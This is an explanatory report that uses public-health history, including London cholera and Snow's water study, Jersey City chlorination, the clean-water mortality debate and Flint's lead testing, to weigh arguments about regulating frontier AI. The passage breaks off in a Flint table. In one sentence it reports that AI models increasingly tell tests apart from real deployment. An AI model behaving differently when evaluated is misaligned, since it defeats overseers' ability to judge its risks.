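# Public-health regulatory failures as analogies for governing advanced AI

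## What these comparisons claim and the ideas they rest on

People who draw public-health analogies for AI governance use the history of older hazards, such as unsafe water, the sedative thalidomide, tobacco, lead, asbestos and epidemics, to argue for how governments should oversee artificial intelligence. Advocates of strict rules point to people who died while officials waited for proof of harm, and opponents point to patients who died while officials held back a useful medicine. Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

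Doctors had identified black lung, the coal miners' disease, by the middle of the 19th century, but the US government did not begin to oversee its cause, coal dust, until 1969. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, cites this history along with hydraulic gold mining and the 1929 stock market crash, and concludes that regulation almost always comes well after the public has begun to suffer from a technology's drawbacks. The column criticizes AI companies that ask for regulation but, it argues, want only the kind they have designed themselves. A reader who accepts this general rule could infer that AI will follow the same pattern unless governments act sooner.

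The past episode in such an argument is the source case, and the present question, here AI, is the target case. The writer names some features that the two share and carries a conclusion across. Written out in full, the black-lung argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Coal dust harmed miners slowly, mine owners profited from the work, and no federal agency had power over the hazard.
2. Because of those facts, the government acted about a century late, and miners died who need not have.
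3. AI may also do harm that is slow to show, its makers also profit, and no agency has full power over it.
4. So governments should act on AI before the harm is plain.

The argument depends most on step 2, which is rarely defended separately. Officials may have been slow to act on coal dust because the disease develops over years, because no agency had the authority, or because mine owners had political influence in Washington. Each explanation supports a different lesson. If the owners' influence explains the delay, it hardly matters whether AI's harms are slow to appear, and the relevant comparison is with the influence of AI companies. Step 4 also depends on a judgment about the harm done by acting early against a hazard that turns out to be small.

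### Warning, model and counter-warning

The black-lung column is a warning against repeating a delay that led to deaths. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) gives another, with social media as the source case. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, describes how platforms gave outside researchers access to their data and later ended it. They could do so because no US law required them to maintain access. Such warnings can give legislators a reason to act quickly but, on their own, little idea of what the law should require.

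Other writers offer a past institution as a model to copy. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, points to the American record of regulating banks, medicines and nuclear materials. She suggests mandatory testing of advanced AI systems, among other measures. A contributor to the Los Angeles Times, in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), prefers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear firms created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island so that their experts could inspect one another's plants. The contributor sits on the institute's advisory board, so the praise calls for some caution, but the article also acknowledges the limits of the comparison. AI firms will not want to lend out key employees or risk exposing trade secrets. Self-regulating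 industries also behave partly because they fear government intervention, and the contributor doubts that Washington can still make that threat believable. A past institution is therefore harder to use as a model than as a warning, because it must have worked, and for reasons that also hold for AI.

Some opponents of AI regulation draw the opposite lesson from history, that regulation itself did the harm. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and he has likened resistance to AI to Britain's "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of a motor vehicle. The academic blog Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) replies with the history he leaves out. Parliament passed those laws for steam traction engines, mainly because the engines might frighten horses, and dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz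 had built a petrol car. In 1931 Britain abolished its speed limits for cars altogether. More than 7,000 people died on the roads in 1934, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists. In 1935 Britain introduced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, which the police enforced, and deaths fell by more than a tenth in its first year. One year's figures can't show how much of that fall was due to the limit, but the episode shows how easily both supporters and opponents of regulation can use the same history, depending on where they end it.

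The history of encryption controls is a more substantial counter-warning. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, recounts how the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software until the late 1990s. Determined foreign users obtained it anyway. There is some evidence that American software firms lost sales to foreign rivals, and the weakened "export-grade" versions left security holes. In 2023, researchers found one such weakness in a radio standard that public-safety organisations use. In public health, the usual counter-warning is drug lag, the delay in access to useful medicines that critics attribute to approval rules. Drug lag figures in the American dispute of 2026 over an "FDA for AI", named after the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines.

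### The vocabulary of regulation

Premarket approval bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has judged evidence of its safety, and sometimes of its benefit. New medicines are the standard example. Under post-market monitoring, a regulator collects reports of harm once a product is in use and can restrict or withdraw it. Car recalls work this way, and the newsletter essay *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products* uses them as a pattern for dealing with AI systems that act beyond their instructions. Many regimes use both, because some harms take years longer to appear than a premarket trial lasts.

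The burden of proof determines whether the maker must provide evidence of safety or the regulator must provide evidence of harm. A drug company has to show that its new pill is safe enough to sell, whereas an agency that wants to limit dust in a factory generally has to show that the dust makes workers ill. Requiring the regulator to show harm works badly when latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm, is long. The cancers that asbestos causes commonly take decades to appear, and during those years the regulator has little evidence of harm and the maker can truthfully report few victims.

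These choices can lead to two kinds of error. A missed hazard is a real danger that regulators acted on too late or not at all, as with black lung. A false alarm is a restriction that regulators impose against a danger that turns out to be absent or much smaller than feared. The rule requiring a man with a red flag comes close, since the worry about horses faded with time. A stricter approval rule usually reduces missed hazards but leads to more false alarms and longer waits. A single vivid case can't show how often each error has happened.

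### Two dilemmas about timing

Much of the dispute over AI is about when to act, and people on both sides borrow the "dilemma of control" that David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course cheaply, but they cannot yet see what it will do to society. By the time they can, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Vermeer uses the internet as an example. A different early design for the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, might have made censorship by authoritarian governments harder. He concludes only that people with other concerns might have foreseen other risks, not that stronger government control at the start would have been better.

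Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He advised decision-makers who cannot foresee the results of their choices to prefer ones they can later reverse or correct, so his remedy was not simply to regulate early. His advice applies as much to regulators as to engineers, because a licensing law that nobody can repeal and a product that nobody can recall both lock in a decision made without knowing its results. AI developers make such a decision when they publish a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves, because they cannot take them back.

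The evidence dilemma is a newer idea from Bengio and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park and drew on more than 100 experts. The dilemma is that governments that act on AI risks before the evidence is firm may entrench measures that fail or do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed and act too late. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to gather and is hard to assess. Evidence also comes slowly because pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will perform or what risks it will pose in use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment.

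The two dilemmas overlap but differ. Collingridge worried about a technology becoming too entrenched for society to change. Bengio and colleagues add that a bad rule can become entrenched too, so a cautious regulator also has reason to fear acting too early. They make no policy recommendations, and the dilemma itself doesn't imply one. To decide whether to act now or wait, a person has to estimate how bad the harm would be, how fast it would arrive and how hard each mistake would be to undo. People bring in past cases because they seem to supply those estimates ready-made.

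### What scholars of analogy advise

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI, from brains and black boxes to electricity and nuclear weapons. The closest to public health are AI as an environmental pollutant, because of the energy used in training, and AI as a "societal pollutant" that degrades online information. The list includes AI as a product subject to safety regulation, but not AI as a medicine awaiting approval or AI as an epidemic.

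Maas gives reasons to think the choice of comparison affects policy. Analogies with asbestos and genetically modified organisms had a marked influence on early public debate about nanotechnology, so a public-health comparison has already helped shape how people saw one new technology. He also cites a 2011 experiment in which participants who read a description of crime as a "beast" leaned towards policing and punishment, while those who read of it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. A majority of the "virus" readers still preferred law and order, but it was a smaller majority than among the "beast" readers.

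Maas objects to using analogies unreflectively. People who settle on one analogy tend to forget that others were available and would have suggested different laws. The analogy may also omit an important trait of the technology or imply one it lacks, and it can keep people from studying the technology directly. Maas wants policymakers to ask which features a comparison emphasizes, which it hides, and which institutions would gain authority if it prevailed. He holds that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right for a figure of speech, but it is too lenient toward an argument like the one about black lung, which contains a claim about what caused a delay and a prediction about AI, either of which can be false.

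Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, object to the habit of reasoning from a single episode, usually the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on precautions for gene-splicing. They recommend comparing several cases and attending to the differences as well as the similarities. They compare nuclear secrecy, the biotechnology and biomedicine of the 1970s, and forensic techniques such as the lie detector. The biomedicine case includes a public-health failure, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis to observe the disease. This and similar scandals led Congress to pass the National Research Act of 1974, which required local boards to review federally funded research on human subjects. Each board had to include at least one member to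 represent non-scientific concerns.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version for Issues in Science and Technology, sets out what the cases have in common: researchers' self-policing was never enough, oversight had to reach beyond the research community, and reviews had to recur as the technology changed. Using several cases protects against relying too heavily on one, but less against choosing them all with the conclusion already in mind. The two historians favour democratic oversight and may well have noticed first the episodes that support it.

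Vermeer's RAND study compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on features such as the severity of the risk, the cost of entering the field and whether there is something physical to control. His conclusions depend on how AI turns out. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, he thinks parts of the nuclear regime may suit it. If the risks prove minimal, he considers the internet's light, privately led governance the better guide. If AI is both dangerous and cheap to make, he looks to genetic engineering and urges caution about anything like the encryption controls. None of his four cases is a public-health regime, though early fears about genetic engineering included microbes that might cause cancer. He chose the cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy them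 and because they differ from one another, so their selection is not evidence that drug or water regulation fits AI badly.

### A test for any case

This advice reduces to asking whether the shared feature caused the outcome in the source case and whether AI has that feature. An analogy supports its conclusion only if the answer to both is yes. A failed analogy doesn't refute its conclusion, since there may be other grounds for regulating AI early or for holding off.

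In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard could build a laboratory for gene-splicing research. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) presents the city's response as a blueprint for AI. In its account, a board of residents, including a nurse and a nun, heard evidence for months and proposed safeguards, and biotechnology firms then settled in Cambridge because the ground rules were known. Aidinoff and Kaiser tell a similar story and mention the city's later nickname, "Genetown". But they also list Ann Arbor, Bloomington, Madison, Princeton, Berkeley and San Diego as places where civic groups worked out local rules, and Bloomington did not become a comparable biotechnology centre. Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT. Clear rules may have helped the industry there, but it is safer to conclude only that they did not prevent its growth, which is a weaker lesson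 than the blueprint needs. A more serious problem for the comparison is that Cambridge could inspect laboratories inside its city limits, whereas a company can train a frontier model in one place and offer it almost everywhere. The same two questions, whether the policy caused the outcome and whether AI is similar enough for the lesson to carry over, apply to every case from cholera onwards, and to counter-warnings as much as to warnings.

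### AI oversight at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Belli observes that the Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, both rely mainly on companies' own tests and disclosures. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that states were legislating in its absence. According to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), 131 state AI bills became law in 2025. The White House has opposed such laws by executive order, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar some new state duties on developers. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government stops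 lower ones from making their own rules on a matter. One of the bill's two sponsors proposed in November that stricter state laws should be allowed to stand. The main federal arrangement is a voluntary commitment that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* complains that no American authority licenses frontier AI or requires independent tests before release. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe promises of investigations but no settled plan for legislation.

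## Cholera, typhoid and the first safe water supplies

Cholera reached Britain in October 1831 and killed 6,536 people within months, according to Vauxhall History, a local-history site. The disease causes violent diarrhoea and can kill a healthy adult in a day. Private companies supplied London's water at the time, and several pumped it from the stretch of the Thames into which the city's sewers emptied. London's population grew from just over a million in 1801 to 2.6 million in 1851. Newcomers to English cities crowded into tenements that often had no sanitation except a cesspool (Tassier 2026, *The Decline and Fall of Miasma Theory*).

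Most doctors and officials blamed miasma, a poison they believed spread through foul-smelling air. The belief fitted what they saw, since cholera was worst in the undrained, stinking districts where the poor lived. Edwin Chadwick, the civil servant who led the sanitary reform movement, wanted to get filth out of houses and streets as fast as possible. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* recounts that in the 1840s and 1850s the authorities banned cesspits in towns and sent refuse straight into the rivers. London's sewer commissioners, Chadwick among them, also flushed accumulated filth from the sewers into the Thames. Cholera came back in 1848 and had killed about 14,000 Londoners by the end of 1849.

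Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, conclude that the reformers' sewers helped to spread cholera because they emptied into the Thames, which supplied much of London's drinking water. This is very likely true, but how much flushing waste into the river added to the spread is harder to estimate. Cholera had killed thousands before Chadwick's programme began, the city was much larger by 1849, and we cannot observe what would have happened if London had kept its cesspools.

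### The Water Act and the two companies

Parliament regulated London's water supply before most officials believed that water carried cholera. The Metropolis Water Act of 1852 barred companies from taking household water from the tidal Thames after August 1855. It also required them to filter river water and cover reservoirs close to the city. Londoners had complained for years that their water was dirty, scarce and expensive, and the general belief that filth was unhealthy gave Parliament enough reason to act. John Snow, a doctor known for his work on anaesthetics, had published a more specific theory in 1849. He argued that cholera began in the gut, that something in patients' evacuations passed it on, and that sewage in drinking water could therefore infect a whole district.

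Before the next epidemic, the Lambeth Company moved its intake from the middle of the city to Thames Ditton, upstream of the tide and of London's sewage. Its rival, the Southwark and Vauxhall Company, kept pumping at Battersea. In 1849, when both companies drew from the dirty part of the river, the districts that Lambeth partly supplied had suffered slightly more than those supplied only by Southwark and Vauxhall. William Farr, who compiled the official death statistics, pointed out that in 1853 the first group suffered less than the second.

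Those districts might have differed in other ways. In his 1856 article *Cholera and the Water Supply*, Snow describes a better comparison. The companies had once competed for customers across much of south London, so their pipes ran down the same streets and neighbouring houses often had different suppliers. Both companies served rich and poor, and as far as Snow could tell, the two groups of customers there, about 300,000 people in all, differed only in their water. When cholera returned in the summer of 1854, he set out to identify the supplier of every house in which someone had caught a fatal case.

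Snow did not rely on what residents told him. He asked for receipts and tested the water for salt. The dry weather had let seawater travel further up the Thames than usual, so a gallon of Southwark and Vauxhall water held nearly forty grains of salt and a gallon of Lambeth water less than one. The University of East Anglia's *Snow's "Grand Experiment"* gives the figures from his table, which covers the first seven weeks of the epidemic:

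| Supplier | Cholera deaths | Houses | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 1,263 | 40,046 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 98 | 26,107 | 37 |
| Rest of London | 1,422 | 256,423 | 59 |

The death rate was about 8.5 times as high in the Southwark and Vauxhall houses as in the Lambeth houses (315 against 37). The ratio was highest at the start. In the first four weeks, 107 of every 100,000 Southwark and Vauxhall customers died, against 8 of every 100,000 Lambeth customers, a ratio of more than thirteen. In the last ten weeks the figures were 916 and 180, a ratio of about five. Snow's theory can explain this fall, because people who had caught cholera from water could then pass it to others whose supply was clean.

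This was close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances sort people into groups almost as a researcher would by drawing lots. But nobody assigned houses to the companies at random, and the Southwark and Vauxhall total includes districts that Lambeth's pipes did not reach, where something else might have raised the death rate. Snow checked this once he had a count of each company's houses by subdistrict. Mortality in the districts with only Southwark and Vauxhall water was just slightly higher than among that company's customers in the subdistricts both companies supplied. In every shared subdistrict, Southwark and Vauxhall's customers died at a much higher rate than Lambeth's, so any other cause would have had to vary from house to house with the water supply.

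Snow's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many deaths resulted from the Act's three-year deadline. Over the whole epidemic, 3,706 Southwark and Vauxhall customers died, counting only deaths with a known supplier. At Lambeth's death rate, about 630 would have died. Roughly 3,000 people may therefore have died because one company had not yet moved its intake. Some delay was unavoidable because new waterworks take time to build, but Lambeth had moved its intake before the epidemic began.

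### Why officials rejected Snow's explanation

Snow is more famous for another investigation that summer, in which he traced a burst of deaths in Soho to a pump in Broad Street. He persuaded the local authorities to remove the pump's handle, but the outbreak was already in decline, so the removal proved little. The Board of Health considered his theory that water carried the disease and reported that it saw "no reason to adopt this belief".

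The Board had some excuse. Hunger, crowding, foul air and dirty water occurred in the same places, and Snow could not show anyone the organism responsible, which Robert Koch identified only in the 1880s. The available statistics also favoured the accepted theory. Officials had recorded the elevation where victims lived, because believers in miasma thought it stayed close to the ground, but Farr did not add the water supply until 1853. Jimenez and colleagues put more weight on prestige. To accept Snow's theory, the reformers would have had to admit that the sewers they had campaigned for had fouled the river and spread the disease.

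Many officials also took a compromise position, accepting that impure water made cholera worse but denying that it carried the specific poison. *Water Supply in Relation to Health and Disease*, a medical article of the period, quotes one inquirer, Dr Greenhow, who accepted that bad water made cholera much worse but called it "only one cause amongst several". Another, Dr Sutherland, listed decaying matter in water as a predisposing cause and discussed Snow's theory without naming him. In 1856 the Board itself published a report on how impure water had affected London's cholera epidemics, and Snow took his subdistrict counts from it. The distinction made little difference to the water companies, since both views favoured a cleaner intake. It was crucial for sewage, because a person who thought the danger lay in the air could regard the river as a safe place to put sewage.

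### The Great Stink and the epidemic of 1866

In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames smelled so bad that members of Parliament could hardly work beside it. Within weeks they passed a law that let the Metropolitan Board of Works borrow £3 million to build intercepting sewers, which its engineer, Joseph Bazalgette, had already designed. The sewers caught the city's waste before it reached the river and carried it well downstream. This removed both the smell and the real hazard, which was sewage in the water, although many supporters mistakenly thought the smell itself caused disease.

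Much of the East End was not yet connected to London's new sewers when cholera returned in 1866 and killed more than 5,000 Londoners, most of them there. Farr traced the outbreak to the East London Water Company. The company insisted that it filtered all its water, but customers had found eels in their pipes, and a government inquiry established that the company had supplied water from uncovered reservoirs, in breach of the 1852 Act. Parliament did not create the post of water examiner, to inspect the companies' supplies, until 1871. Jimenez and colleagues date the acceptance of Snow's discovery to 1866, eight years after his death.

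### Jersey City's chlorine

Typhoid, which also spreads through sewage in water, remained common in American cities after 1900. Jersey City, New Jersey, had contracted for a new reservoir to replace a badly polluted river supply, and the contract called for "pure and wholesome" water. The works began delivering water in 1904, but the city was dissatisfied and went to court on 1 August 1905. According to the judge's opinion, *Mayor of Jersey City v. Flynn* (Stevens, 1908), the city asked to take over the works for whatever part of the $7,595,000 price the court found due.

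Stevens found in 1908 that the water fell short of the contract two or three times a year. He ordered the private company that ran the works to pay for sewers in the surrounding country or to propose "other plans or devices" within three months. The company's medical adviser, John Leal, chose chlorine, which he had used to disinfect the homes of patients with infectious diseases. Leal hired the engineer George Fuller, who designed and built a treatment plant in 99 days. The plant began treating about 40 million gallons a day on 26 September 1908.

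Nobody asked the residents before the plant began chlorinating their water. The Science History Institute's podcast episode *Jersey City's Secret Water Experiment* (2026) emphasizes that Leal and Fuller built the plant secretly and that there was no large-scale testing or approval process. Leal did have some evidence from his own laboratory experiments and from England, where engineers had disinfected Maidstone's reservoir and pipes with chlorine after a typhoid outbreak in 1897 and Lincoln had chlorinated its supply in 1905. The secret cannot have lasted long, because a second trial, over whether the plant worked, opened three days after the plant started running.

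Experts for both sides testified over 38 days. In May 1910 William Magie, the special master the court had appointed to examine the plan, ruled that the chlorine plant could make the water pure and wholesome and that it removed dangerous germs. Higher courts upheld him. He had to decide only whether the water met the contract, not whether the company should have sought permission first. By the time Magie ruled, Jersey City had been drinking chlorinated water for more than a year and a half. Other cities copied it quickly, and Race (1918) wrote in *Chlorination of Water* that over forty million people had chlorinated supplies. He thought no other sanitary measure had achieved so much so cheaply.

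### How many lives clean water saved

The economists David Cutler and Grant Miller published the best-known estimate in 2005, based on 13 American cities between 1900 and 1936. The cities had introduced filters and chlorine in different years, so they could compare death rates before and after each change while allowing for each city's usual level and trend. They concluded that clean water accounted for 43 per cent of the fall in total mortality and 74 per cent of the fall in infant mortality.

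Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940, reworked the original data and added other measures, such as sewage treatment and standards for milk. Their earlier rejoinder, *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2019), reports that 79 of the 410 infant death counts contained errors. They also objected to the population figures used to calculate death rates. For Detroit in 1917, the original study used an estimate of slightly over 600,000, while a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses gives more than 800,000. Correcting that figure lowers the city's death rate for the year from 1,894 to 1,405 per 100,000.

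The table shows the estimated effect of filtration under each set of choices. The effects are in percentages, most of them converted from the logarithms that the two groups of economists report.

| Analysis | Infant deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 13 cities, as published in 2005 | 35% lower | 15% lower |
| 13 cities, data errors corrected | 12% lower | 12% lower |
| 13 cities, consistent population figures as well | 12% lower | 8% lower |
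| 25 cities, 1900–1940 | 11–12% lower | 1–2% lower, not distinguishable from zero |

In their *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"*, Cutler and Miller (2020) accept the data errors and the much smaller effect on infants. They defend their result for total mortality but revise it from 43 to 38 per cent of the decline. Death rates in their cities fell by about 30 per cent, so an effect of 12 per cent is roughly two-fifths of the decline. The two sides also disagreed about when some cities began treating their water. Cutler and Miller reran their model with all 8,192 combinations of the disputed dates, and every result fell within the margin of error of their own estimate.

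Anderson and colleagues reply that the estimate is fragile for other reasons. When they use a more standard model, control for other health measures and include all 25 cities, the effect explains only 8 to 14 per cent of the decline. They add that a 2018 study of the same 13 cities, which Cutler co-wrote, found that filtration lowered total mortality by about 4 per cent.

Both sides' work supports a real benefit from clean water. Filtration sharply reduced typhoid, and an 11 or 12 per cent fall in infant deaths is a large gain from one public work. The evidence no longer supports the claim that clean water caused most of the fall in infant deaths, and its share of the total decline depends heavily on how researchers build their models. Anderson, Charles and Rees suggest that better living conditions and nutrition were the main causes, but in a research brief Anderson and colleagues call this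 "an educated guess". Their data begin in 1900, when mortality had been falling for decades, so the dispute has little bearing on what cleaner water did for London in the 1850s.

Despite chlorination's reputation, the researchers found that it had no effect on overall mortality across the 25 cities. In a separate study, summarized in NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, they found that it cut infant mortality by 9 per cent among Black families and had no observable effect among white ones. Black infants may have been more vulnerable because of poor nutrition, or their families may have lacked the means to boil water. Works in Progress' *American water is too clean*, an essay against the federal water rules that Congress introduced in the 1970s, still uses older figures, which credit clean water with half of the fall in overall mortality and three-quarters of the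 fall in infant mortality. It cites them to praise the local governments that cleaned the water.

### Acting before anyone knows the mechanism

In *What a cholera map can teach us about trusting AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Zhigang Yao uses Snow's map of the Soho deaths to argue for medical AI whose results people can question and investigate. He discusses how to examine a model's output rather than how governments should regulate AI companies. This report draws the comparisons with AI regulation that follow from the history, not from a published argument.

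Supporters of early AI rules can point to the Act of 1852, which Parliament passed without knowing what caused cholera, some thirty years before Koch's work. They can argue that governments likewise need not wait until researchers can explain how a frontier model arrives at its outputs. This argument is sound but incomplete. The Act worked because it required water to be drawn from above the sewage, which made it safer whether the danger was a chemical poison, rotting matter or a microbe. When theories conflict, a rule that helps under each of them is a good choice. For AI, a duty to report serious incidents might be such a rule, since it would be useful whether the main danger proved to be misuse, accident or loss of control. A ban on one design would not qualify if it rested on a single theory about that design's dangers.

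Opponents can point to Chadwick, who acted early and with expert support, but whose remedy moved filth from thousands of separate cesspools into a river that whole districts drank from. A regulator with the wrong theory may not notice that a rule only moves a hazard instead of removing it. The American encryption controls, which left security holes behind, had a similar fault. An AI rule could also move a hazard if, for example, it drove risky work from companies that officials can inspect to companies that they cannot.

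Whether to act before the mechanism is clear therefore depends partly on the other evidence. Most experts accepted Chadwick's mechanism, but he had no measurements showing that his remedy reduced deaths. Snow had measurements but had not identified the organism that caused cholera. Ignaz Semmelweis was in the same position as Snow when he showed in Vienna in 1847 that handwashing greatly reduced deaths from childbed fever in a maternity clinic. Jimenez et al. report that other doctors resented the suggestion that they were harming patients and could not fit his result into their theory of disease, and that the profession did not accept it until more than twenty years after his death. In these cases the measured result was a better guide than the accepted explanation. There are exceptions, such as the Romans, who drained swamps because they thought that tiny creatures in the air there caused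 disease, and so removed the mosquitoes that spread malaria.

Snow's measurement relied on unusual advantages, which makes it a less encouraging precedent for AI. Cholera killed within days, registrars recorded each death with an address, and neighbours got their water from different suppliers. No comparable register links injuries to particular AI models, and many people use several models at once. Regulators could create some of these conditions by requiring incident reports that name the model, or by having companies release a new system in some places before others so that researchers have a comparison group. These measures would help with harms that are frequent and quick to appear, but much less with a rare disaster, since the evidence about London's water came from repeated epidemics.

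The Jersey City case seems to support letting AI companies release products without prior approval. A regulator that demanded years of evidence would have delayed chlorination, and some children would probably have died in the meantime. But the water company built the plant because a court had found its water impure and was about to make it pay for sewers, and it then had to defend its choice against hostile experts. This resembles a regime in which the law sets the result, the company picks the method and a court reviews it afterwards. Such a regime suits chlorination because an operator can stop the treatment by closing a valve, whereas a developer can't withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download. One success also doesn't show how often untested treatments do harm. Any estimate of how many people would have died because of an approval rule depends on how many lives chlorine saved,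 and the reanalysis makes that number much less certain than Race supposed.

The 1866 epidemic is most relevant to existing AI laws. The law required the East London company to filter its water, and the company said publicly that it did, but no official regularly checked. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 run the same risk to the extent that they rely, as Belli observed, on companies' reports about themselves.

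## Drinking-water law from 1974 to Flint

The United States had no general, enforceable federal standards for tap water until 1974, more than sixty years after Jersey City began chlorinating. Cities built and ran most of the waterworks, and state health departments supervised them. The federal government relied on its power over interstate commerce, so the bacterial standards it issued in 1914 bound only the suppliers of trains and ships that crossed state lines. The states copied later versions, often only as guidance. *The Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974* (Higgins et al., 2017) describes a patchwork of state and local rules that dealt mostly with supplying enough water and little with its safety. Typhoid had almost disappeared by mid-century, and few people saw a need for more regulation.

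In 1969 the federal Public Health Service surveyed 969 water systems and found that 41 per cent did not meet its guidelines. State and county officials had not inspected most of the systems in the previous year. In November 1974 the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, reported a link between cancer deaths around New Orleans and drinking water from the Mississippi. Its researchers compared whole parishes (Louisiana's counties), so they could not rule out other causes as well as Snow had by comparing neighbours. Congress passed the Safe Drinking Water Act within weeks, but the scare can't be the whole explanation, because the Senate had already passed a version in 1973.

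Chemists also showed in 1974 that chlorine reacts with organic matter in river water to form chloroform, which soon proved to cause cancer in laboratory animals. Leal could hardly have discovered this in 1908, and a pre-approval trial lasting a few years would probably have missed it too. The benefit of chlorination still far outweighed the risk, but chemists found the risk only through post-market monitoring.

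### Goals, limits and quotas

Under the Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first sets a health goal for a contaminant, the level at which it expects no harm to anyone, with a margin of safety. This goal is zero for most carcinogens and is not enforceable. The agency then sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as feasible, taking cost into account. Suppliers must sample their water on a schedule, report the results and warn customers if they break a limit. States do most of the enforcement if their rules are at least as strict as the federal ones, and the EPA can step in if a state does not act.

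By 1986 the EPA had regulated only about two dozen contaminants. Congress ordered it to set standards for 83 within three years and for another 25 every three years after that. The quota led the EPA to write standards, but it also obliged the agency to keep finding contaminants to regulate whether or not they posed much risk. Congress abolished the quota in 1996. The EPA now has to decide every five years whether to regulate at least five more contaminants. It must publish a cost-benefit analysis for each new limit, and may choose a weaker limit if the benefits do not justify the cost.

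Since then the EPA has found it hard to add new limits. Erik Olson of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that often sues the agency, describes one case to Congress in *Testimony of Erik D. Olson* (2026). In 2011 the EPA decided that it should regulate perchlorate, a rocket-fuel ingredient that interferes with the thyroid and can harm brain development in infants. By February 2026, after several lawsuits, it had proposed a limit but not finalized one. The proposed limit was at least ten times as high as the one Massachusetts already enforces. Olson blames both the 1996 procedure and opposition from water utilities.

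### Flint changes its water

Most lead gets into water after it has left the treatment plant, from service pipes and household plumbing, so a limit at the plant would miss it. The EPA's 1991 lead rule instead requires large systems to treat their water to reduce pipe corrosion and to test for lead at customers' taps. If more than a tenth of the samples contain over 15 parts per billion (ppb) of lead, the system has exceeded the "action level" and must warn residents and take further steps, which can include replacing pipes. The City of Flint's *Frequently Asked Questions* points out that exceeding the action level is not in itself a violation.

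Flint, Michigan, a poor city of about 100,000 people, was run by an emergency manager whom the state had appointed to fix its finances. In April 2014 the city stopped buying treated lake water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River, to save money until a new pipeline was ready. The phosphate that Detroit added to its water had built up a protective layer inside Flint's pipes. The river was high in chloride, which corrodes metal, and the city added no corrosion-control chemicals, as Langkjær-Bain recounts in *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data*. Edwards (2016), in *Flint Water Study Results*, explains that the new water broke down the layer and left loose lead and iron in the pipes. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using Flint's water at an engine plant because it was corroding parts.

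Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality had told Flint that it could monitor its water for a year before deciding on treatment. In emails published by Flint Water Study (2015), EPA official Miguel Del Toral wrote in February 2015 that the city was already required to control corrosion. The state first assured the EPA that Flint was doing so, then admitted in April that it was not. Flint did not return to Detroit's water until October 2015. The law was in force throughout, and both the state and the EPA had the power to make the city comply.

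### Two discarded samples

The lead rule's test should have exposed the problem. It calls for samples from the homes most likely to have lead in their plumbing, taken after the water has stood in the pipes for at least six hours. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) reports that the city aimed for 100 samples in the first half of 2015, got 71, and did not take them from the highest-risk homes. Officials also advised residents to run their taps before the six hours began, which can flush lead out of the pipes. In late June a state official emailed the city that the 39 results so far put it over the rule's action level, and that he hoped the rest would be below it.

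SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017) reproduces all 71 results. Eight were above 15 ppb: 18, 20, 21, 22, 29, 42, 42 and 104. The next highest were 13 and 11. The state told the city to discard the 20 and the 104. The rule works with the 90th percentile, the value that about nine-tenths of the samples do not exceed, and removing those two results changed it as follows:

| Samples counted | Above 15 ppb | Share | 90th percentile |
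|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 | 8 | 11.3% | 18 ppb |
| 70, with either high result removed | 7 | 10.0% | 13 or 15.5 ppb |
| 69, with both removed | 6 | 8.7% | 11 ppb |

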